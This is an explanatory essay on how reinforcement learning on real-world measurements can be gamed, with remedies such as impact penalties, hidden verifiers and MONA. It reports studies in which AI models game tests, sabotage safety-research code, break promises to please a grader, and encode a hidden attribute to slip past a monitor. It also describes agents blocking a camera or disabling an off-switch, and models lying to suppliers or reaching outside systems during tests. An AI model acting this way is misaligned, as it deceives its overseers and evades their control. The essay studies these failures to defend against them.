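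Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
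- In 8, the structure used for the fit was not the one the team had predicted.
- In 24, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence of the order.
- In 3, the compound was correctly identified but already known.

The third error was the most common, and it shows a limit of the instrument as well as of the software. Two metals such as tin and antimony can occupy separate, regularly arranged positions in a crystal, which makes it ordered, or share the same positions at random, which makes it disordered. Atoms with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered crystals can have nearly identical patterns. One of the A-Lab's supposed discoveries, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, was probably a known variant of the pigment Naples yellow.

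Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, the team explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Their manual reanalysis of the patterns, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left 4 inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. In the corrected paper, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel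 materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

The correction largely concedes the point about novelty but defends the narrower claim that the robots usually made their targets. Neither side suggests that the A-Lab gamed anything. Its algorithm looked for ways to make a fixed list of targets, and nobody had trained it to produce results the software would accept.

But the same software would make a poor reward signal. A policy that was rewarded for new compounds and could choose its own targets would score well by proposing ordered versions of known, easily made materials. It would make the known material, and the software would report it as a discovery. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the dispute, that "contact with the physical world does not remove interpretive risk."

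### False hits in drug screening

Drug researchers have dealt with misleading measurements on a much larger scale. In a high-throughput screen, machines test many thousands of chemicals to find ones that stop a protein from working. Researchers call a chemical that appears to do this a "hit".

Many hits in a drug screen are false because some molecules clump into tiny particles at the concentrations used. The protein being tested sticks to these particles and stops working. The instrument correctly measures the drop in the protein's activity, but the same clumps would disable many unrelated proteins too, so the chemical is not a promising drug. Researchers can test for this simply by adding a little detergent, which breaks up the clumps.

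*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (Babaoglu et al., 2008) traces the cause of every hit in one screen. The screen looked for molecules that block beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Of 70,563 molecules, 1,274 seemed to block it at first, but 95 percent of those were sensitive to detergent, and the researchers classed them as molecules that clump together.

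That left 70. Of these, 25 were beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin, and they blocked the enzyme. Another 12 were molecules that react with proteins indiscriminately. The other 33 either turned out to be clumpers after all or gave results that the researchers couldn't reproduce. The screen found no molecules that bound specifically and reversibly to the enzyme.

Choosing the highest readings makes this problem worse. Suppose each reading is the sum of a real effect and an artefact, which are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_real and σ_artefact. Among candidates that score m points above average, the average real effect is

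m × σ_real² / (σ_real² + σ_artefact²).

If artefacts vary three times as much as real effects, a candidate that scores 100 points above average is really only 10 points better, on average. The beta-lactamase screen was even harder because useful molecules were rare and molecules that clump together were common.

Repeating the test helps if the artefact is random noise. Averaging nine repeats would cut the noise to a third, and half of a high score would then be real. But repeats don't remove an artefact caused by clumping, because a molecule that clumps will do so every time. This problem could be worse for a policy that designs its own molecules than for a screen of a fixed collection, because the policy could learn which kinds clump and propose more of them.

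### Volkswagen's emissions software

A reading can also be accurate during a test but fail to reflect how the system behaves afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

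A laboratory emissions test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and follows a set schedule of speeds. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that some of its cars had a second engine calibration intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The test instruments worked properly, and the cars were clean on the rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, had exposed the problem in 2014 by studying emissions from cars in use. After the admission, the EPA added tests designed to look for such software (Vehicle Service Pros, 2015).

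People wrote this software on purpose, but a policy could learn the same behaviour by trial and error if it controlled a device during and after tests, received its reward only from the tests, and could tell when it was being tested. The chatbot that manipulated only susceptible users had similarly learned to tell them apart from other users.

An alloy has no controller, so it can't behave differently when somebody is testing it. That makes materials harder to game than engines or robots, but a policy could still tune an alloy to the test conditions. For example, a bar that withstands a load during a one-minute test may slowly stretch under the same load over a year.

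### Do further checks catch false readings?

The strongest counterargument to these cases is that people caught all of them. Researchers found the radio with an oscilloscope and the clumping with detergent, measurements outside the laboratory revealed Volkswagen's cheating, and other chemists found the A-Lab's mistakes. A real effect usually has several consequences that different instruments can detect, and a false reading tends to reproduce only one of them.

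Superconductivity is a good example because a superconductor has no electrical resistance and also expels magnetic fields. A faulty contact can make a sample's resistance appear to vanish, but it won't make the sample expel a magnetic field. A laboratory that checked both properties, on samples it had made more than once, would be very hard to fool, so Cubuk's claim is most convincing for superconductivity, the property he named first. Use in a product is another tough test, because an engine part that is weaker than its measurements indicated will eventually fail.

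The value of several checks depends on how different they are. If a false result has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent checks, only one in a thousand false results will pass all three. But three X-ray machines would all give the same ambiguous pattern for a disordered crystal. Sealing the sensors wouldn't help either, because the ambiguity doesn't come from tampering. Xu and colleagues work out a condition under which no experiment a laboratory can run would distinguish between two explanations. More data won't help in that case, so the laboratory needs a different kind of measurement.

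Some useful checks take little extra work. Running the detergent test only on the 1,274 hits would add less than 2 percent to the number of tests in the beta-lactamase screen. In optical experiments run by language models, *OPERA* (2026) compares scores with a withheld reference to count how often the score improves when the physical result does not.

An AI system can sometimes find a measurement fault by itself. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was adjusting the angle at which a liquid meets a surface, with a target of 65 ± 1 degrees. Partway through, the system identified and corrected a measurement failure, and the angle went from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, still just outside the target range. This is encouraging, but correcting the fault also helped the system towards its goal. A policy trained only on the reading would have no incentive to correct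 an error that made its results look better.

Other checks take too long to serve as a training reward. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. If an expert needed half a day to check each X-ray pattern by hand, checking them all would take about 35 working weeks. The dispute over the A-Lab's results took more than two years to lead to a correction, and Volkswagen's software had been in cars since the 2009 model year. A jet engine part may have to run for years before anyone knows how well it lasts.

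A developer will therefore be tempted to reward every sample on the quick reading and save the slow checks for the best few. This works well for a scientist who wants one real discovery, because the checks can reject false ones before anybody relies on them. It works less well for training, because the policy learns from every quick reading, including those of samples that nobody checks. If a slow check rejects the highest-scoring alloy, the policy may already have spent months learning to make similar ones.

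## What harm can training on real systems do when the measurement is sound?

Training a policy on a real system can do damage even when every reading is correct. A policy has to try bad actions before it can tell them from good ones, and a bad action may break a real machine. Training can also teach a policy to cause harm that the reward doesn't count. A habit that earned reward on one task may also appear on other tasks, where nobody is measuring its effects.

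### Trial and error on real equipment

Training on a real system can do harm that can't be undone. In a simulator, an engineer can save the state of a chemical plant, let the policy open the wrong valve and cause an explosion, then reload. An engineer can't reload a real plant after a pipe bursts. Similarly, a customer who left over an absurd price may not come back when the price returns to normal.

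A reinforcement learning algorithm can't avoid all mistakes, because it has to try actions with uncertain results to learn whether they work better than what it already does. The harm depends on how many of these experiments it runs and how dangerous each one is. Suppose a building's controller makes a decision every five minutes and experiments with 5 percent of them, or about 14 a day. If one experiment in 10,000 wrecks a machine, a single building loses a machine about every two years, and a company that runs the same controller in 1,000 buildings loses more than one a day.

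Practising in an isolated environment first reduces the risk, as long as the isolation works. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests that its staff had believed were isolated.

### DeepMind's cooling controller

The five-minute and 5 percent figures come from a real controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google, working with the building-management company Trane, trained a policy on the cooling plants of two occupied sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the policy read 50 sensor values and adjusted up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its reward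 was the negative of the energy the plant had used.

For three months at each site, the policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the policy used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and the occupants were as comfortable as before. The savings might be larger in an ordinary building, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial.

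The researchers had no accurate simulator, and a day of operation produced only about 300 data points. They had roughly ten times as much data from the old controller but got better results without it. The old controller left many settings unchanged, so a network trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the conditions alone. This is a good practical argument for exploration, because a cautious operator's records can't show what a different choice would have done.

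The easiest way to save energy is to stop cooling, so the reward would have been useless without limits. The researchers and building staff wrote 59 limits on what the policy could order and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, dropped those it expected to break a sensor limit, and chose from the rest, even when it was experimenting. It never sent an order that broke the 59 limits, but the sensor limits held only when the network's predictions were right. The rule-based controller sometimes broke the sensor limits too.

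Writing the limits was hard because the facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the policy with no allowed action, and the old controller then took over. Others forbade the policy from doing sensible things that the old controller did, so the engineers relaxed those limits.

The researchers also kept some decisions out of the policy's control. Its network covered only the next 15 minutes, but the plant's large refrigeration machines, called chillers, weren't allowed to switch on or off more than once every two hours. Hand-written rules therefore decided how many chillers to run. The policy also didn't set the order in which the chillers took turns, which is chosen to even out their use over several weeks. An operator could switch the policy off at any time.

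The policy learned to work around a faulty thermometer. The sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water had a limit of 45°F. The policy learned to set that chiller to 47°F, and the water in the main pipe came out at 45°F. This saved energy without breaking the limit. But the policy was only matching one sensor's reading to the other's. If the main sensor had been the faulty one and read 2°F low, the same setting would have sent out water above the limit.

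Later results are encouraging but scattered. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre from a policy trained on recorded data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites savings of 3 to 5.5 percent in a tropical facility and describes the use of such methods in full-scale data centres as at an early stage.

Google's own data centres are the most famous case and the hardest to assess. The widely quoted 40 percent cut in cooling energy, reported in 2016, came from a neural network's recommendations. Critics objected that nobody outside Google could reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count Google's system as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms it, though Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to Google's. The disagreement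 may be partly about terminology, because a network that predicts the next 15 minutes and picks the best setting is close to ordinary predictive control.

### A penalty for damage nobody listed

A list of limits covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Liu and colleagues had a model search simulated regulations for loopholes, and found that adding a rule after each discovery did not stop the model from finding subtler ones. Another approach is to penalise any large change to the world, whether or not it is listed.

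Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty of this kind called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the system some extra goals, which it never pursues. The system only estimates how well it could pursue them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect towards extra goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let Q_i(s, ∅) be the same quantity after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

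Penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the system is trained on

R′ = R − λ × Penalty / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Dividing by the second sum turns the penalty into a fraction of everything the system could have achieved by doing nothing.

In this invented example, a factory robot has to fetch a box. The shortcut knocks over a widget machine and spills some oil, while the detour takes longer. The last three columns give the most reward the robot could still earn towards each extra goal.

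| Action | Reward for the box | Making widgets | Painting | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The shortcut's penalty is 10 + 0 + 2 = 12, out of a possible 30. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 12/30 = 0.73 and the detour 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/30 = 0.88, so the robot takes the detour. If λ is below about 0.27, it takes the shortcut.

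Nobody had to tell the robot that the machine was valuable, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, and even arbitrary goals can be used to detect the damage. Turner and colleagues generated their extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough. However, they tested the method in tiny grid worlds, where the learner could work out how well it could achieve each goal by exploring for thousands of episodes. For a factory or a market, a developer would have to estimate this.

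The penalty also depends on the baseline the world is compared with. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the system is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, the system can gain by undoing what it was rewarded for. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to the rubbish. Without the robot the vase would be lost, so rescuing it incurs a penalty. The robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to cancel the penalty.

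The formula above avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but it can miss delayed effects. In one test, the system would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appears to change very little. With the experiment's settings, the penalty for disabling it on the first step is 1, but comparing that action with being shut down would make the penalty 250. The simplest version of the method failed this test. Looking several steps ahead fixes the calculation but requires a model that predicts what will happen. The lack of a good model may be the reason for training on the real system.

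A more basic objection is that the penalty discourages useful change. It counts gains in ability as well as losses because a system gains ability by avoiding being switched off, but a laboratory also gains a great deal of ability by discovering a better superconductor. When λ was above 1 in Turner and colleagues' main tests, the system never finished its task. Finishing ended the episode and made every extra goal unattainable, so the full penalty applied and the reward came to 1 − λ, which is negative.

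The penalty can also miss ordinary harms, because it measures what the system can still do, not how other people are faring. The office controller saved money by letting rooms reach 29 degrees and wearing out the compressors. The penalty could catch the wear, because worn compressors would reduce the controller's ability to cool the building later. But it would barely increase when staff sweated through an afternoon, because the controller could cool the rooms again the next morning.

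*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves on guessing the weight λ by adjusting it as results come in. It guarantees a bound on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. That would suit small, frequent harms that someone can recognise, such as overheated rooms. It would be less reassuring for harms such as explosions, where even the first occurrence could be severe.

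### Feeds trained on engagement

Social media feeds are probably the largest systems that companies already train on real people's behaviour. Most predict how a user will react to each post and rank the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. People's reactions therefore shape what the system shows next, though not quite through the trial and error of the earlier examples. The measurement is sound in the sense that the recorded clicks really happened.

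The weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply was furious or friendly. But the formula subtracted points for posts that a user was likely to report, so Twitter had accounted for some of the harm.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's personalised feed. In February 2023, they asked 806 users about posts from that feed and about the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Anger appeared in 62 percent of the political posts chosen by the algorithm, compared with 52 percent of the newest political posts. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 percent, compared with 38 percent. The algorithm's political posts also made readers feel worse about the other side.

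Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's views, a harm that users' answers wouldn't measure.

The audit shows what the feed selected and how readers reacted at the time, but not whether using the feed for months changes people. Experiments on that question have had different results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic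 social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved only the hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

The two results are compatible, since a chronological feed changes many things besides hostility and can even contain more political posts. An effect of 2 points is small for one person but may not be small for a country, and it does not appear in the engagement figures. These feeds only selected from posts that people had already written, unlike the language models that learned to write disinformation for simulated audiences.

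### Habits that spread to other tasks

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave badly on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that were open to such cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with research on detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts.

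Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. A much simpler measure, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Anthropic's result suggests that the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends on whether the model regards the cheating as wrong. If so, rewarding a language model for spoofing, which its training text describes as a crime, might do more damage to its general conduct than rewarding a small trading program for placing the same orders.

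The experiment made cheating easy to find, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen by accident. It also started with a faulty reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that try to please their grader, a habit that can develop even when the reward is correct. Such a model behaves the same as one that tries to do what its users want, except when what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

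The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI created a conflict by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, for an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

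| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents showed that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. They didn't make it more dishonest, since it had already broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any of them. The model also increasingly sided with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This is useful evidence because a model has no obvious reason of its own to prefer either kind. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

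The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it weakens the assumption that any reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

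### Why a habit grows during training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. A related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In a simple form, it is

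change in the average trait = Cov(w, m) + transmission.

Here m is the amount of the trait in each of the model's attempts at a task, and w is the factor by which training changes how often the model makes that kind of attempt. The covariance is positive when attempts with more of the trait earn more reward. The transmission term covers changes in the trait within each kind of attempt.

Training can reinforce a habit that nobody rewards directly, as long as the habit accompanies higher reward. Suppose a model starts 10 percent of its attempts by working out what the grader will check. Those attempts earn 0.6 on average and the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that start this way rises to 11.8 percent after one round and passes half after 13 rounds.

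*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested this on a language model learning school mathematics. The reward depended only on the final answer, while the researchers tracked features, or patterns in the network's internal activity. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew, and those associated with wrong answers generally shrank. These changes levelled off after three to five training steps, although the model's answers kept improving, so a trait that the reward strengthens does not necessarily keep growing.

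Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, proposed the same hypothesis. If a developer trains a model on 100 different tasks, a trick that works on only one of them earns reward in 1 percent of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it throughout. Varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick, so the remedy could encourage this more general strategy.

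None of these studies tested rewards from live markets. They used programming tasks, school mathematics and theory, so we can only guess whether their results apply to a model trained on its profits. A market might be safer in one respect, since it has no grader whose preferences a model could learn to guess. But a company that wanted one model to run many kinds of business might train it on all of them at once and score it on each business's bank balance. Doing whatever raised the balance would work in every business, and a model that followed this strategy would keep its promises to suppliers only when that was profitable.

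## How can rewards and measurements be made harder to game?

A developer can change the reward to block each kind of gaming separately. In the office-building example, four corrections would put the honest policy first:

| Policy | Original monthly reward | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest saving | $1,200 | None | $1,200 |
| False reading | $2,500 | Use a meter that records continuously | −$200 |
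| Manipulation of the supplier | $1,800 | Subtract the supplier's loss of $2,100 | −$300 |
| Uncounted costs | $2,000 | Subtract $2,500 for lost work and $1,000 for worn compressors | −$1,500 |
| Hidden risk | $1,500 in 49 months of 50 | Deduct $2,030, the fair price of insurance against a spike | −$530 |

These corrections work perfectly because their designers already knew every trick and what it cost. Real developers know much less, so their remedies are less precise.

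### Separate instruments and hidden tests

A separate instrument prevents false readings if the policy can't influence it or predict when it will take a reading. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for making a program run faster might alter the timer. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, uses verifiers that build the timing program themselves and confirm that the function they time is the one the software uses.

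Another of its checks tests an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that ignored every error would seem to run all the test programs successfully, so the verifier includes some that should stop with an error. Similarly, a materials laboratory could slip in bars of a known weak alloy and discard the day's results if those bars tested strong.

Such checks take money and testing time. They also can't help when the reading is accurate but doesn't show what it was meant to show, as with the circuit that picked up radio waves, or when the gaming happens outside the instrument. For example, the electricity supplier's payment was real regardless of how many meters the building had.

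A developer can also keep a second measure out of the reward and use it only to check progress. If the measure were part of the reward, the policy would learn to satisfy it too. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a program that checks whether code meets a formal specification for every possible input. The models improved on three sets of problems withheld from training, one of which used a programming language and a checker they had not trained with. A trick that fooled only the original checker would probably not have worked on the new one.

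Hiding a measure from the policy also prevents the policy from learning from it, however informative it is. The measure also becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. If a developer trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score, the choice favours versions that happen to score well because of flaws in the measure, just as picking the best of many backtests favours lucky strategies.

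### Waiting for losses to appear

Delaying the reward gives slow harms time to show up. A reward calculated after a year would reflect the wear on the compressors that a monthly reward misses. Rare losses are harder to catch this way. The price spike comes in one month out of 50, so a twelve-month delay would have only about a 22 percent chance of including one. For a 95 percent chance, the developer would have to wait more than twelve years.

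A clawback gives the reward immediately and reverses it if a loss appears later. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, imagines a person who rewards an AI by pressing a button, in the discussion below *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton. The person could delay the reward until they are sure they won't regret it, or could have an "undo" option that reverses the resulting changes to the network.

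Waiting to give rewards makes them rare, so the learning algorithm has to assign credit among many earlier decisions. Undoing an old reward may also be difficult, because months of later training will have built on it.

Byrnes thinks a waiting period would be good enough for training an AI to make money, since the owner can check the bank account. He doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, where wrong arguments can convince experts for years. He may be too optimistic about training an AI to make money, because a hidden risk can outlast the waiting period, as it can with postponed bonuses for fund managers.

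### Charging for price impact and harm

A charge for price impact can remove the profit from moving a price. In the earlier example, a trader holds a contract on N shares and makes λQ(N − Q) by buying Q shares just before the close. The developer could value the contract at what the price would have been without those purchases. That subtracts λQN from the reward and leaves −λQ², so the purchases only lose money.

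Nobody can observe that price, so the developer has to estimate λ. If the estimate is 20 percent too low, the reward becomes λQ(0.2N − Q). With the earlier numbers, the best policy would buy 1,000 shares and gain $1,000. Without the charge, it would buy 5,000 and gain $25,000. A rough estimate therefore removes most of the incentive. But if the charge depends on completed trades, it doesn't deter spoofing, because a spoofer moves the price with orders that never trade.

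The developer could also subtract other people's losses from the reward. When the two sellers in the pricing simulations raised their prices from $1.47 to $1.93, they gained $229 together and their customers lost $388. Subtracting the customers' loss would turn the sellers' gain into a loss of $159. But the developer would need to know the demand for the product and the competitive price, and would give up profit to protect strangers. Impact penalties don't require a list of harms, but they discourage useful changes as well as harmful ones.

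### Limiting how hard training pushes

A developer can limit how far training optimizes the reward without changing what the reward counts. One common method is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy. Another is to stop training early.

A third method, quantilization, has the system choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions that a trusted policy would take, instead of looking for the single best action. If the trusted policy does something disastrous once in 10,000 actions, the new policy does so at most once in 1,000. But the developer gives up any gain from a strategy that the trusted policy would hardly ever try.

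These limits apply to all four kinds of gaming, but only loosely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the distance between two policies is a poor measure of danger. Changing a supplier's quote from $1.35 to $1.00 barely alters an email, but it makes an honest negotiation dishonest. The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose when nobody can tell whether gaming has begun. Quantilization also needs a policy that can be trusted, which is hard to find, since several language models lied to suppliers in the vending simulation without any training on its profits.

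### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its developers at Google DeepMind wanted to prevent gaming that takes several steps, even when nobody can recognise it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ sets how much the later ones count. If disabling a sensor now leads to a high reward next week, training reinforces disabling the sensor. MONA works differently:

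1. The system takes one step, such as writing a test or sending an email.
2. An overseer predicts how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The system's score for the step is its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.
4. Training adjusts that step using that score alone, and no later reward flows back to it.

The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make money with a computer. It discovers that it can email people ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the compressed version eventually brings in money. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks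 it is a good idea.

### What the MONA experiments found

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back a reward could be credited to earlier actions.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

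In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that the right answer always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and those of an otherwise identical English teacher more doubtfully. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationality labels, which confirms that it was using them. Swapping the labels made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

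The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game when a box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of planning horizons.

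These results show that the mechanism works when the gaming needs at least two steps. They are weaker evidence about real tasks, because the researchers designed each environment to contain a trick, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. In a further experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for almost nothing. The agents tried signals, such as opening at 0.0001 to indicate a high limit, but ended up bidding competitively under both ordinary training and MONA. So it is unknown whether MONA would prevent the kind of collusion that pricing algorithms have learned.

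### What MONA gives up

MONA stops working if the approval depends on a step's actual outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The gaming came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step looks good in advance.

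MONA won't teach a strategy if an overseer can't see why it would work. Silver and Sutton want to get rid of this kind of prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation of MONA, and say it would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. Byrnes notes that two groups at DeepMind describe strategies beyond human understanding in similar language, one as a benefit and the other as a danger, and he thinks both are right.

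MONA can still outperform imitation, however. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. MONA can also keep any grounded reward that arrives within a step. If a step consists of making and testing one alloy, the measured strength still counts, and the system loses only the credit for later discoveries that the test made possible. But a system that spends three months preparing a business for its first sale would lose nearly all of its grounded reward, because the sale comes many steps after most of the work.

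Larger steps preserve more of the reward but leave more room for gaming within a step, and MONA doesn't prevent that kind of gaming. The model in the programming task could still have written code that listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would try better monitoring first.

### Letting users correct the reward

Silver and Sutton would instead keep the distant outcomes and let users correct the reward. In their two-level plan, the system learns to maximise a combination of grounded signals, which a neural network at the upper level chooses based on the user's goal and reactions.

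If a health assistant's user complained of exhaustion, the network could give less weight to their step count. A few complaints could therefore steer a large amount of automatic learning. The plan mainly targets harms that nobody thought to measure, since users can still object to them. Silver and Sutton expect it to correct many bad rewards before they do serious damage. In their example, a system makes too many paperclips, people become alarmed, and the reward changes before the system uses up the Earth's resources.

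In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive. That suits a plan based on correction, because people mostly speak up when something is wrong. Silver and Sutton propose something close to training a reward network on such replies, but the team decided not to do this because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the differences between the network and what users want. Silver and Sutton's network would keep changing, which should help if users notice the problem.

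### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes argues that choosing between rewards doesn't help if all of them are bad. An AI could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. Giving steps less weight would make this less rewarding, but the tracker would be just as easy to fool. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the AI a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing it.

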